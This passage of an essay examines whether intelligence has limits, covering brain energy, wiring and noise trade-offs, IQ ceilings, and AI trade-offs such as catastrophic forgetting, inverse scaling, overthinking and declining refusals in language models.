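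The reply is less convincing for judgement. Children also learn moral language by copying adults, so learning by imitation doesn't rule out real judgement later. The important question is whether a verdict can change what the model does. In one simulated exercise, Opus 5 called an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", and did not carry it out. Judgement may have governed its conduct, or post-training may have taught it to imitate a more careful character. Researchers could learn more by deleting such verdicts from a model's reasoning and checking whether it then attacks. If it still refused, something other than the verdict would have stopped it.

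## Trade-offs that limit brains

To gain ability, a brain must use more energy, space or time, or lose accuracy. Biologists have measured many of these trade-offs, so the evidence that brains face them is strong. It is much less certain that they put humans near the upper limit of intelligence, or that other kinds of mind must face the same ones.

### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. *The Limits of Intelligence* (Douglas Fox, Scientific American, 2011) puts the share at 65 per cent for newborns. For infants, *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) gives 60 per cent, and *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) gives a figure closer to 50.

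The cortex uses most of its energy for communication. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along thin fibres called axons. Researchers can use the energy needed for each spike and the brain's energy supply to calculate how many spikes the cortex can sustain. Laughlin and Sejnowski report an average of about five spikes per neuron per second in rats and fewer than one in humans.

Brains can save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. A group of 100 neurons can carry 96 bits of information when 50 of them fire, because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50. When only 10 fire, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose them, enough for 44 bits. The group then carries nearly half as much information with a fifth of the spikes. But idle neurons also use energy, so having too many of them is wasteful. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite estimates that efficiency is highest when between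 1 and 16 per cent of neurons are active.

Food once limited brain size more than it does now. According to Fox's 2015 update, *The Physical Limits to Genius* (Scientific American), great apes use about 9 per cent of their calories on their brains and may have to forage for eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks that humans could devote a larger share to their brains only because cooking let them get more calories from their food, though archaeologists disagree about when cooking began. Food is no longer a serious obstacle for most people, since a second brain running at 15 watts would need about 310 extra kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a sandwich.

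### Wiring and delay

If each of *U* units in a network connects directly to every other, the network needs *U*(*U* − 1) connections. Ten units need 90, and 1,000 units need 999,000. Brains avoid this growth by connecting neurons mainly to near neighbours. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct connection at about one in 100 for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for distant neurons. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each small module of human cortex connects to about 1,000 others. A signal could then reach up to a million modules in two steps, so signals can still cross the cortex quickly.

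Even sparse wiring takes up a growing share of a larger brain. White matter contains the long-distance axons, and grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections. Across 59 mammal species, white matter volume grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. Hofman reports that white matter makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and 35 per cent of a human's, and predicts about half for a primate brain roughly twice the size of ours.

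How fast white matter grows as a brain gains neurons depends on the brain's design. According to figures in *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles a primate's white matter but quadruples a rodent's. A limit worked out from rodents would have ruled out the human brain. In a 2015 update that corrects his earlier human neuron count, Fox calculates that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

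Longer axons also mean longer delays. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, doubling the speed requires four times the width and energy, and 16 times the volume. Thickening every axon would also push neurons further apart, so signals would have further to travel. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an analysis in which local delays are shortest when axons and other branches fill about 60 per cent of the grey matter, which is about what anatomists find.

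Brains therefore reserve thick axons for a few connections. Werbos and Wack report that signals between the two halves of the human brain take a few milliseconds along thick fibres that serve movement, but more than 15 milliseconds along thin fibres from the front of the brain. Larger brains also have more specialised areas, which reduces the need for long connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that this may be a way of coping with size and "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter". Saving too much wiring also seems to have a drawback. In a study of 29 people that Fox describes, those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory.

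### Noise in thin fibres

Smaller neurons with thinner axons would fit closer together but be less reliable. A spike depends on ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's surface that let charged particles through, and heat alone can make a channel open or close at the wrong moment. These errors average out less in a thin axon because it has fewer channels. The random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of channels, so 400 channels are only twice as reliable as 100. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that doubling the strength of a signal relative to the noise takes four times the energy.

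Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated this noise at the level of individual channels. They sent the same input through a model axon 0.2 micrometres wide in 60 trials that differed only in the random behaviour of the channels. About one false spike appeared per second. The timing of real spikes varied by about 0.4 milliseconds where they began and by about 0.6 milliseconds at a point 2 millimetres away. Over that distance, the spikes lost about a quarter of the information they carried, although fewer than 1 per cent failed to arrive.

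In the simulations, axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable, but those thinner than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres produced so many false spikes that communication broke down. Fox quotes Simon Laughlin as placing the breakdown at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, about twice the simulated limit. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* puts typical local axons at 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres, whatever the size of the brain. These axons could be half as wide under the simulated limit, though slower and noisier, but they have almost no room to shrink under the limit Fox quotes.

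### Heat, birth and the best size for a brain

According to Hofman, the human brain produces about 15 watts of heat. Blood carries this heat away, so the brain doesn't have to lose it all through the surface of the head, and faster blood flow could cool a larger brain. He cites a 1995 analysis by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, which found that heat and energy alone would probably not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

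Much of the brain's growth takes place after birth, and Hofman argues that adult brains could become larger without a radical change in development before birth. The need for a baby's head to pass through a pelvis that also suits walking upright may therefore limit brain size less than it seems to. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the energy a mother can supply, rather than the width of her pelvis, determines when a baby is born. Fox's 2015 update adds that surgeons could solve the problem of the birth canal.

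Several researchers have combined such costs to estimate the best size for a brain built like ours, which has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Hofman describes three estimates:

| Model | What gets worse in a larger brain | Best volume |
|---|---|---|
| Prothero and Sundsten | Fibres have less room to enter and leave the folds of the cortex | 2,800 cubic centimetres |
| Cochrane and colleagues | Signal delays outweigh the gain from more neurons and connections | About twice the present volume |
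| Hofman | The cortex crowds out the rest of the brain | About 3,500 cubic centimetres |

In Hofman's model, the parts of the brain outside the neocortex grow until the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrink, and would disappear at about 8,750. He treats 3,500 as the size at which processing capacity is greatest, but the model calculates only volumes, not how well a brain thinks. A slightly larger brain might still reason better because it had more cortex. The calculation also assumes that the brain's design never changes, and it extends the trend far beyond the brain size of any living primate.

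Hofman concludes that humans "have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with an optimal brain size two to three times ours. Cochrane's estimate that human processing capacity is 20 to 30 per cent below the maximum explains this pessimism better, because doubling the brain's volume would then increase capacity by only 25 to 43 per cent. Laughlin likewise told Fox that he expects diminishing returns and doubts that there is a hard limit.

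### Why people are not smarter already

The physical demands of larger brains explain why brains don't grow freely. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked a related question about mental abilities: why has evolution not already given people better memory or attention, if these would help them survive and a drug can produce them? They answer that increasing an ability often does harm beyond some point or weakens another ability.

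Attention is one example of a trade-off. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people who have trouble concentrating, but can impair those who already concentrate well. Focusing too firmly on one thing is dangerous for a driver, who has to notice changes all over the road. Memory can also be too strong, as in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who suffer from memories they cannot put aside. These cases show that people can have too much focus or memory, but not that judgement has a maximum, since a driver who was better at choosing when to focus would both concentrate better and notice more.

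Marco Del Giudice and Bernard Crespi proposed a general framework for these conflicts in *Basic Functional Trade-Offs in Cognition* (2018). They describe any goal-directed system by four properties:

- **Performance** is how well the system achieves its goal, including its speed and accuracy.
- **Efficiency** is how little it spends on doing so.
- **Robustness** is how well it keeps working when something goes wrong.
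- **Flexibility** is how well it adapts to new conditions or goals.

Improving one property often worsens another. A spare copy of a circuit makes a brain more robust but uses energy, while a circuit built for one task may be efficient but inflexible. Conflicts also occur within a single property, as when a person answers faster but makes more mistakes. Noise in axons fits the framework well, since extra channels make axons more robust but less efficient.

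Del Giudice and Crespi intend their framework to cover artificial systems as well as natural ones. It shows where to look for trade-offs, but measurements are needed to determine how much of one trait a system must give up to gain another. Two designs could both have to trade speed against accuracy even if one were a thousand times faster at the same accuracy.

In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh found a direct conflict between two abilities. About 20 healthy adults spent six days learning unfamiliar symbols for numbers. While they practised, one group received a weak electric current over the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps people handle quantities. A second group received it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the front, and a third received a sham treatment.

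Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh measured how well people learned the symbols' values and whether they recognised those values automatically. To test automatic recognition, they showed two symbols of different sizes and asked which was physically larger. Someone who reads the values automatically will answer more slowly when the physically larger symbol stands for the smaller number, as most people do when comparing a small 8 with a large 3.

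Stimulating the parietal area improved learning but made recognition less automatic, while stimulating the prefrontal area had the opposite effects. A current that merely disrupted the brain would probably have harmed both abilities, so this pattern is better evidence of a trade-off than a single loss would be. But each group had only a handful of people, so the result needs larger replications. The trade-off may also be specific to electrical stimulation, since ordinary practice improves people's arithmetic and also makes it more automatic.

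### From brains to all minds

Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel extend the argument from brains to every possible mind. Kelly, a technology writer, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well, and concludes that no mind can be best at everything.

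Kelly also argues that reason must be finite because every physical quantity is, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Even if reason is finite, that does not show that its limit is near the human level. The speed of light is finite, but it is about 25 million times the fastest sprinter's speed. The AI proofs of 2026, which solved problems that human specialists had not, are evidence that humans are below the maximum, at least in mathematics. Kelly could accept this, since he expects machines to exceed people in many separate abilities.

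Hoel, a neuroscientist, proposes a broad "No Free Lunch principle" in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017. He accepts that the mathematical no-free-lunch theorem depends on assumptions about which problems are likely, and relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. An organism that beat every species in that species' own environment would have to withstand heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks no one could build such a creature, even though we can define it, and that a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

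Like the earlier case for specialists, the analogy rules out a mind that is best at everything but not one that surpasses humans. A reader replying to Hoel pointed out that people already outperform lizards on a huge variety of problems. The reader argued that there may be a boundary where every gain requires a loss, but that humans could be far from it. Hoel later added a note saying he expected to see general AI equal to humans in his lifetime, though he still rejected superintelligence. That concession weakens his principle, which doesn't explain why the boundary should lie just above the human level.

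*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024) draws on social evolution to propose that natural intelligence has two ceilings. The first arises because clever animals are good at cheating, which breaks up large groups, so baboon groups reach a couple of hundred at most and chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. Humans passed this ceiling through language and shared ideas, which let strangers cooperate in huge numbers. Miles thinks the second came when culture took over from biology, leaving natural selection nothing to act on, so people stopped evolving to be smarter. He infers that aliens could have better technology than ours but would be no more intelligent.

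However, culture doesn't always stop natural selection. Dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults. If selection for intelligence did stop when humans became able to share ideas, that would explain why we didn't evolve to be more intelligent, but it could have stopped well below the highest level that is physically possible. Miles generalises from a single species to the whole universe, and his limit applies only to minds that evolve naturally. He worries that a process resembling evolution might produce AI that is intelligent but lacks compassion.

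### Whether human abilities compete

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if every mental gain required an equal loss elsewhere. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and later researchers have found it repeatedly. In a varied set of tests, the general factor common to all the tests typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

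The blogger Kaura uses this pattern to argue against Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura observes that some savants function well in the rest of their lives. This would be hard to explain if an exceptional skill required a loss elsewhere, as the serious difficulties of other savants might suggest. An injury or unusual development may occasionally improve how a brain is arranged, but it usually does harm because there are many more ways to damage a brain than to improve it.

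Still, abilities that share limited resources can rise together when those resources increase, as memory and speed did in the machine with more hardware. People may likewise differ in a resource that supports every ability, such as the general health of their brains. The correlations therefore refute the claim that mental abilities must vary in opposite directions, but they don't rule out trade-offs when resources are fixed, or drawbacks the tests don't measure, such as greater energy use.

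Kaura also argues that many human limits come from what evolution selected for and the materials available to it. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and people in groups could benefit from being likeable and relying on others' intelligence. A designer could aim directly at solving problems and drop abilities that a machine doesn't need. A machine might also switch between ways of thinking, focused for one task and wide-ranging for the next. Each state would involve a trade-off, but the machine would not be limited to a single compromise.

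This reply works well against biological limits such as slow axons, neurons' high energy use and narrow pelvises. Fox similarly notes that engineers can redesign a chip from scratch, while evolution has to modify parts that have existed for hundreds of millions of years. The reply works less well against general limits, such as the number of steps any finite mind can complete before a deadline.

### Ashby and the missing IQs over 200

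In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby noted a "total absence" of adults with IQs over 200 and concluded that our intellectual powers are as bounded as our muscular strength.

The gap is expected from how the scale is defined. Modern tests set the average at 100 and usually the standard deviation at 15, and scores follow a bell curve, so a score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. The table shows how many people should reach each score in a world of 8.2 billion.

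| IQ | Share of people at or above it | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

Only one or two people in all of human history would be expected to reach an IQ of 200, and Ashby's sources had tested a tiny fraction of humanity. Scores that far from the average may not follow the normal curve exactly, and tests contain too few hard questions to measure such people anyway. But since fewer than one such person would be expected among those tested, finding none is no evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

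An IQ also describes a person's position relative to others. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning tomorrow, test publishers would recalibrate the tests, the average would still be 100, and scores above 200 would be as rare as before. Werbos and Wack note that performance on IQ tests did rise during the twentieth century, by about 30 points, without a biological change in the brain. A score of 200 was easier to get under an older scoring method, which divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old would score 200.

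Ashby drew an optimistic conclusion from the supposed ceiling. The Romans could not have bred slaves as strong as a steam engine, but later engineers found other sources of power. He thought machines could amplify intelligence in a similar way, by doing most of the work of selecting an answer. When he chose between two plumbers, he made a one-bit choice, which then determined his secretary's 15.6-bit choice of one number among 50,000 in the telephone directory.

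Ashby noted that a workman with a thousand horsepower at his disposal supplied only about a tenth of a horsepower himself. He wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. IQ measures rank, so multiplying it by 10,000 is meaningless. But his comparison with muscles doesn't depend on that figure, since human strength never limited the strength of engines.

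## Trade-offs in artificial learning systems

Skull size doesn't limit artificial neural networks, and developers can give them more memory and electricity, so biology can't be the cause of any trade-offs between their abilities. Researchers have found trade-offs between learning new things and keeping old ones, between learning quickly and doing several tasks at once, and between speed and accuracy. Adding parameters or hardware affects each trade-off differently.

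### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Training a network on a new task can erase an old skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve both tasks. For example, a tiny network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, they are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3.

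1. Training on task A raises both weights from 0 to 1, and the network correctly answers 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Training on task B changes only the first weight, because the second input is 0. The weight rises to 3, and the network correctly answers 3.
3. On task A, the network now answers 3 + 1 = 4.

The network could have done both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer to each. Training on B did not lead to this solution because B's examples contain no information about A. If the trainer keeps alternating between the tasks, the error on A after each round of B halves, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on. This rehearsal works, but the trainer has to keep the old examples and spend time retraining on them.

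Extra capacity also reduces interference between tasks, because different tasks can then use different weights. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, cite two methods of reducing interference. One slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, which leaves less freedom to learn new ones. The other freezes the old network and adds new units for each task. This completely prevents forgetting, but the network grows with every task.

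Developers of language models often avoid the problem by fixing the weights after training. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* that this limits how much new knowledge a model can absorb, although it can still learn a task from its prompt.

Part of the conflict would remain even with unlimited memory. Suppose a learner tracks a quantity that sometimes changes, and moves its estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If it moves halfway, its original estimate has only 0.1 per cent of the weight in the current one after ten observations. If it moves a tenth of the way, the original still has 35 per cent. The faster learner adapts sooner to a real change, but random noise misleads it more. A perfect record of the past would help it choose the right speed, but it still couldn't tell immediately whether one surprising observation reflected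 a change or noise.

### Learning quickly and doing several tasks at once

People can talk while walking but can't do two sums in their heads at the same time. Musslick and colleagues proposed that such limits come from the way a network shares what it has learned, and showed the effect in small artificial networks. Ravi and colleagues then tested it in a deeper network for a simulated drone. The network had two inputs, a camera image and a GPS position, and two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object. Each task connected one input to one output, which made four tasks. The network could organise them in two ways:

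- **Shared representations.** One group of internal units encodes the image for both image tasks, and another encodes the GPS position for both GPS tasks. Practice at one image task therefore helps with the other. But if the network tries to name an object in the image while locating a GPS position, both groups send signals to both outputs, and the signals interfere.
- **Separate representations.** Each task has its own group of units. Two tasks can run together without interference, but each group has to learn about its input from scratch.

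With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, full sharing would need 10 groups and full separation would need 100.

Ravi and colleagues varied the share of units that the tasks had in common from 0 to 100 per cent. With more overlap, the network learned faster but made more errors when it did two tasks at once. Even the network with no overlap made some errors, so overlap was not the only source of interference. In another experiment, training the network to do two tasks at once made its representations more separate and slowed learning.

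The better arrangement depends on how long the network will be in use. Suppose a sharing network, which does its tasks one at a time, loses a third of the reward for each. Early on, a sharing network that is 60 per cent accurate earns 0.4 per task, while a separated one that is 30 per cent accurate earns 0.3. Once both reach 90 per cent, the sharing network earns 0.6 and the separated one 0.9. But ordinary learning doesn't take length of use into account. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), it pushes networks towards shared representations whenever their tasks have a common structure.

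Ravi and colleagues mention that the limit can be avoided by running several copies of the trained network, one for each task. The copies keep the benefit of fast, shared learning and don't interfere with each other. The memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of tasks, which they consider inefficient. But a brain can't copy itself at all, so this trade-off restricts brains much more than it restricts software.

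### Speed and accuracy

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can spend more time on a question. It can also answer several times and take a majority vote, though the gain shrinks as attempts are added. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three attempts, 84 per cent with five and 92 per cent with eleven.

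With enough hardware, all eleven attempts can run at once and take no longer than one. Extra hardware helps less when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A better model might also be 92 per cent accurate on its first attempt. More capacity therefore reduces the trade-off, but even the better model could usually become more accurate by taking longer.

More time doesn't help if a model tends towards the wrong answer. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five attempts will be right only 32 per cent of the time.

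### When longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned longer. In one, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning. With irrelevant computer code instead of mathematics, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on the mathematical version, and its accuracy on the code version rose when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning.

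They also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Including a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

The largest drop in accuracy is also the hardest to interpret. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers from DeepSeek R1 to each question about counting fruit, and accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shorter answers to 30 per cent for the longer ones. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so earlier mistakes could have caused both the length and the wrong answers. R1's accuracy did not drop when the researchers instead told it how much to reason. Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning lowered it. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic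 tests.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. If the models had always stopped at the first step that gave a correct answer, their average accuracy on questions about images would have been nearly 10 points higher. One model would have improved from 63 to 77 per cent on a general test.

Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. It also counts lucky guesses, and a model that made a new random guess among four options at each of five points would be right at least once 76 per cent of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Caldarella and colleagues found that models abandoned a correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), where lucky guesses are easier.

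The best point to stop reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem and the model's training. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for questions about sound whose performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning improved its accuracy, up to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for wasted reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens. The original collapse was therefore not an inevitable result of longer reasoning.

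### When larger models did worse

Scaling laws predict that loss falls as models grow, but performance on a particular task can still get worse, an effect called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. McKenzie and colleagues tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, including private models that the contestants couldn't use. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes. The researchers proposed four causes of inverse scaling.

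| Cause | Example of a task | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of familiar text | Repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake | Correct the spelling |
| Imitation of human errors | Draw a conclusion from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Reason as badly as people often do |
| An easier task inside the real one | Answer a question after someone has added "not" | Answer the original question |
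| Misleading examples | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judge the bet by its result |

Most of these trends changed direction in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell on four. Adding a single worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on those four.

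Wei and colleagues suggest that small models answer at random, medium-sized ones make a tempting mistake, and large ones avoid it. On yes-or-no questions with an added "not", accuracy might fall from 50 per cent to 30 and then rise to 80 as models grow. But a rising trend didn't mean that PaLM had solved the tasks, because on several of them its largest version still scored close to chance or no better than its smallest.

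### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model can get more questions right and also become harder to rely on. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, using 15 different prompts for each task. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting both refusals and text that doesn't answer the question as avoidant.

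Larger models and those with more post-training were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions, and many of the additional answers were wrong. Suppose that, of 100 questions, an early model gets 30 right, avoids 60 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor gives twice as many right answers but three and a half times as many wrong ones. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

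Better models still failed on easy questions, because most of the improvement came on harder ones. GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor on easy tasks, and no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers would have no reason to expect it to fail at 3,913 + 92.

Post-training clearly contributed to the loss of refusals, because developers often penalised answers that sounded uncertain. Size may also have contributed, since wrong answers became more common with scale even in models without post-training. But small models without post-training often produce text that isn't an answer at all, so when a larger one gives a wrong answer instead, that is only weak evidence of declining judgement.

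Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, and later models are more consistent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models solve the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark it covers except HealthBench. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models still follow an instruction when its details change slightly. Larger models generally did better, but two models with 70 billion parameters scored differently: Llama 3.3 scored 71 and Llama 3.1 scored 57.

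Failures on easy tasks lasted longer. In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* found that the leading models often failed on famous puzzles that researchers had altered to make them trivial. A model that succeeds more consistently may still answer when it should refuse, so the newer results don't show whether models still do this.

### Whether errors become less coherent

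A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high makes a consistent error, while one that jumps up and down makes a random one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide models' errors in the same way. They asked models each question at least 30 times and measured how much of the total error came from inconsistency between the answers. They call this share incoherence. It can rise while a model improves, as in this invented example:

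| Model | Consistent error | Random error | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model makes less of both kinds of error, but most of what remains is random.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their consistent error shrank much faster than their random error.

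Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. In all the leading models tested, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also found more incoherence in longer answers than in shorter answers to the same question, though both groups were about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is struggling, as it may have been for DeepSeek R1.

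None of this shows that models must give up coherence to become more capable, because their total error fell as they grew. Averaging several answers can also reduce random error. With OpenAI's o4-mini, random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 10 answers cut it to a tenth. This is harder for a model that acts in the world, since it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results.

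### The excess-complexity argument

Susnjak and colleagues propose a more general limit. Some neuroscientists think that the brain works best at the "edge of chaos", between rigid order and disorder, and that too much disorder can lead to seizures. Susnjak and colleagues suggest that an AI system could likewise become so complex that its performance levels off or becomes erratic. They explored this idea in a simulation:

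1. An imaginary AI system takes 2, 5, 10 or 20 tests. Its score on each starts at random between 0 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.
2. At each step, every score usually rises by a small random amount, which shrinks as the score gets higher.
3. The average score stands for the system's complexity. Once it passes 0.8, random changes that average zero replace the steady gains.

The simulated systems improved steadily and then became erratic, but only because the third rule required it. The simulation contains no network and no mechanism by which complexity could cause instability. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.8 is arbitrary. Their method of detecting the change succeeded in about 95 per cent of trials with 20 tests. This shows that the method can detect a change they programmed, but not that real systems undergo one.

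A test score is also a poor measure of complexity, because an easier test would raise a model's score, and therefore its supposed complexity, without changing the model. Real networks can become unstable, as when each layer doubles small differences between inputs, but engineers design networks to prevent this, for example by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers.

Susnjak and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 would level off before they became complex enough to be unstable, partly because these models used a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question was. Reasoning models have since weakened this argument, because they can write more tokens for harder questions.

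Progress since 2024 fits neither prediction. Leading models have passed 80 per cent on many tests without becoming erratic, and the length of the tasks they can complete has kept growing rapidly. A defender of the predictions could raise the threshold, but the simulation provides no basis for choosing one value over another.

### Learning itself or present methods

A trade-off is inherent to learning if it would remain even with unlimited hardware and the best possible training. Part of the conflict between old and new knowledge is inherent, because any learner in a changing world must decide how much to trust its past experience. But better training could prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning a new task, because it comes from training on one task without checking performance on the others.

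The trade-off between speed and accuracy also holds for problems that need many steps in sequence, because a learner that stops early has to guess the rest. Fast learning conflicts with multitasking in any single network that uses shared representations, but software can avoid this by running copies of the network.

Inverse scaling, overthinking and the loss of refusals appear to result from current methods, because each varies with training or prompts, and much of the inverse scaling has already disappeared in larger models. The evidence on incoherent errors is less clear. In any agent, small mistakes build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and it is not yet known how well future models will correct their own.

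## Whether intelligence depends on scarcity

Limited resources force trade-offs on brains and machines, but some researchers argue that they also help to produce intelligence. A learner that can't store every case has a reason to look for a rule, and a speaker who can't say everything has to decide what matters. If this is right, removing the limits could make a mind less intelligent.

### Intelligence as a response to shortage

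Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for its tasks. The shortage has three parts:

- **Finite.** The system has limited speed and memory, and has to manage them itself.
- **Real-time.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless.
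- **Open.** Nothing restricts what others may tell the system or ask of it, even if this contradicts its beliefs or exceeds its skills.

"Insufficient" is therefore stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough for every sum it accepts.

On this definition, an agent with unlimited knowledge and resources doesn't need intelligence, because it can follow a procedure known to work. Someone with a complete table of the best tic-tac-toe moves only has to look them up, whereas a beginner has to think. AIXI would not count as intelligent, despite its maximum Legg–Hutter score.

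Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. This is a good reason to study them separately, but it doesn't show that extra resources do any harm. A player who acquires the table of best moves can still do everything they could do before. When resources are this large, the dispute is mostly about what to call intelligence.

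Wang's definition also counts a system as intelligent if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts.

### Slow communication

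Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, points to a different shortage, that of communication. He divides how much an entity can compute by how much it can communicate, and calls the result its embodiment factor. His figures are rough, especially for human computation, which he bases on an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain.

| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
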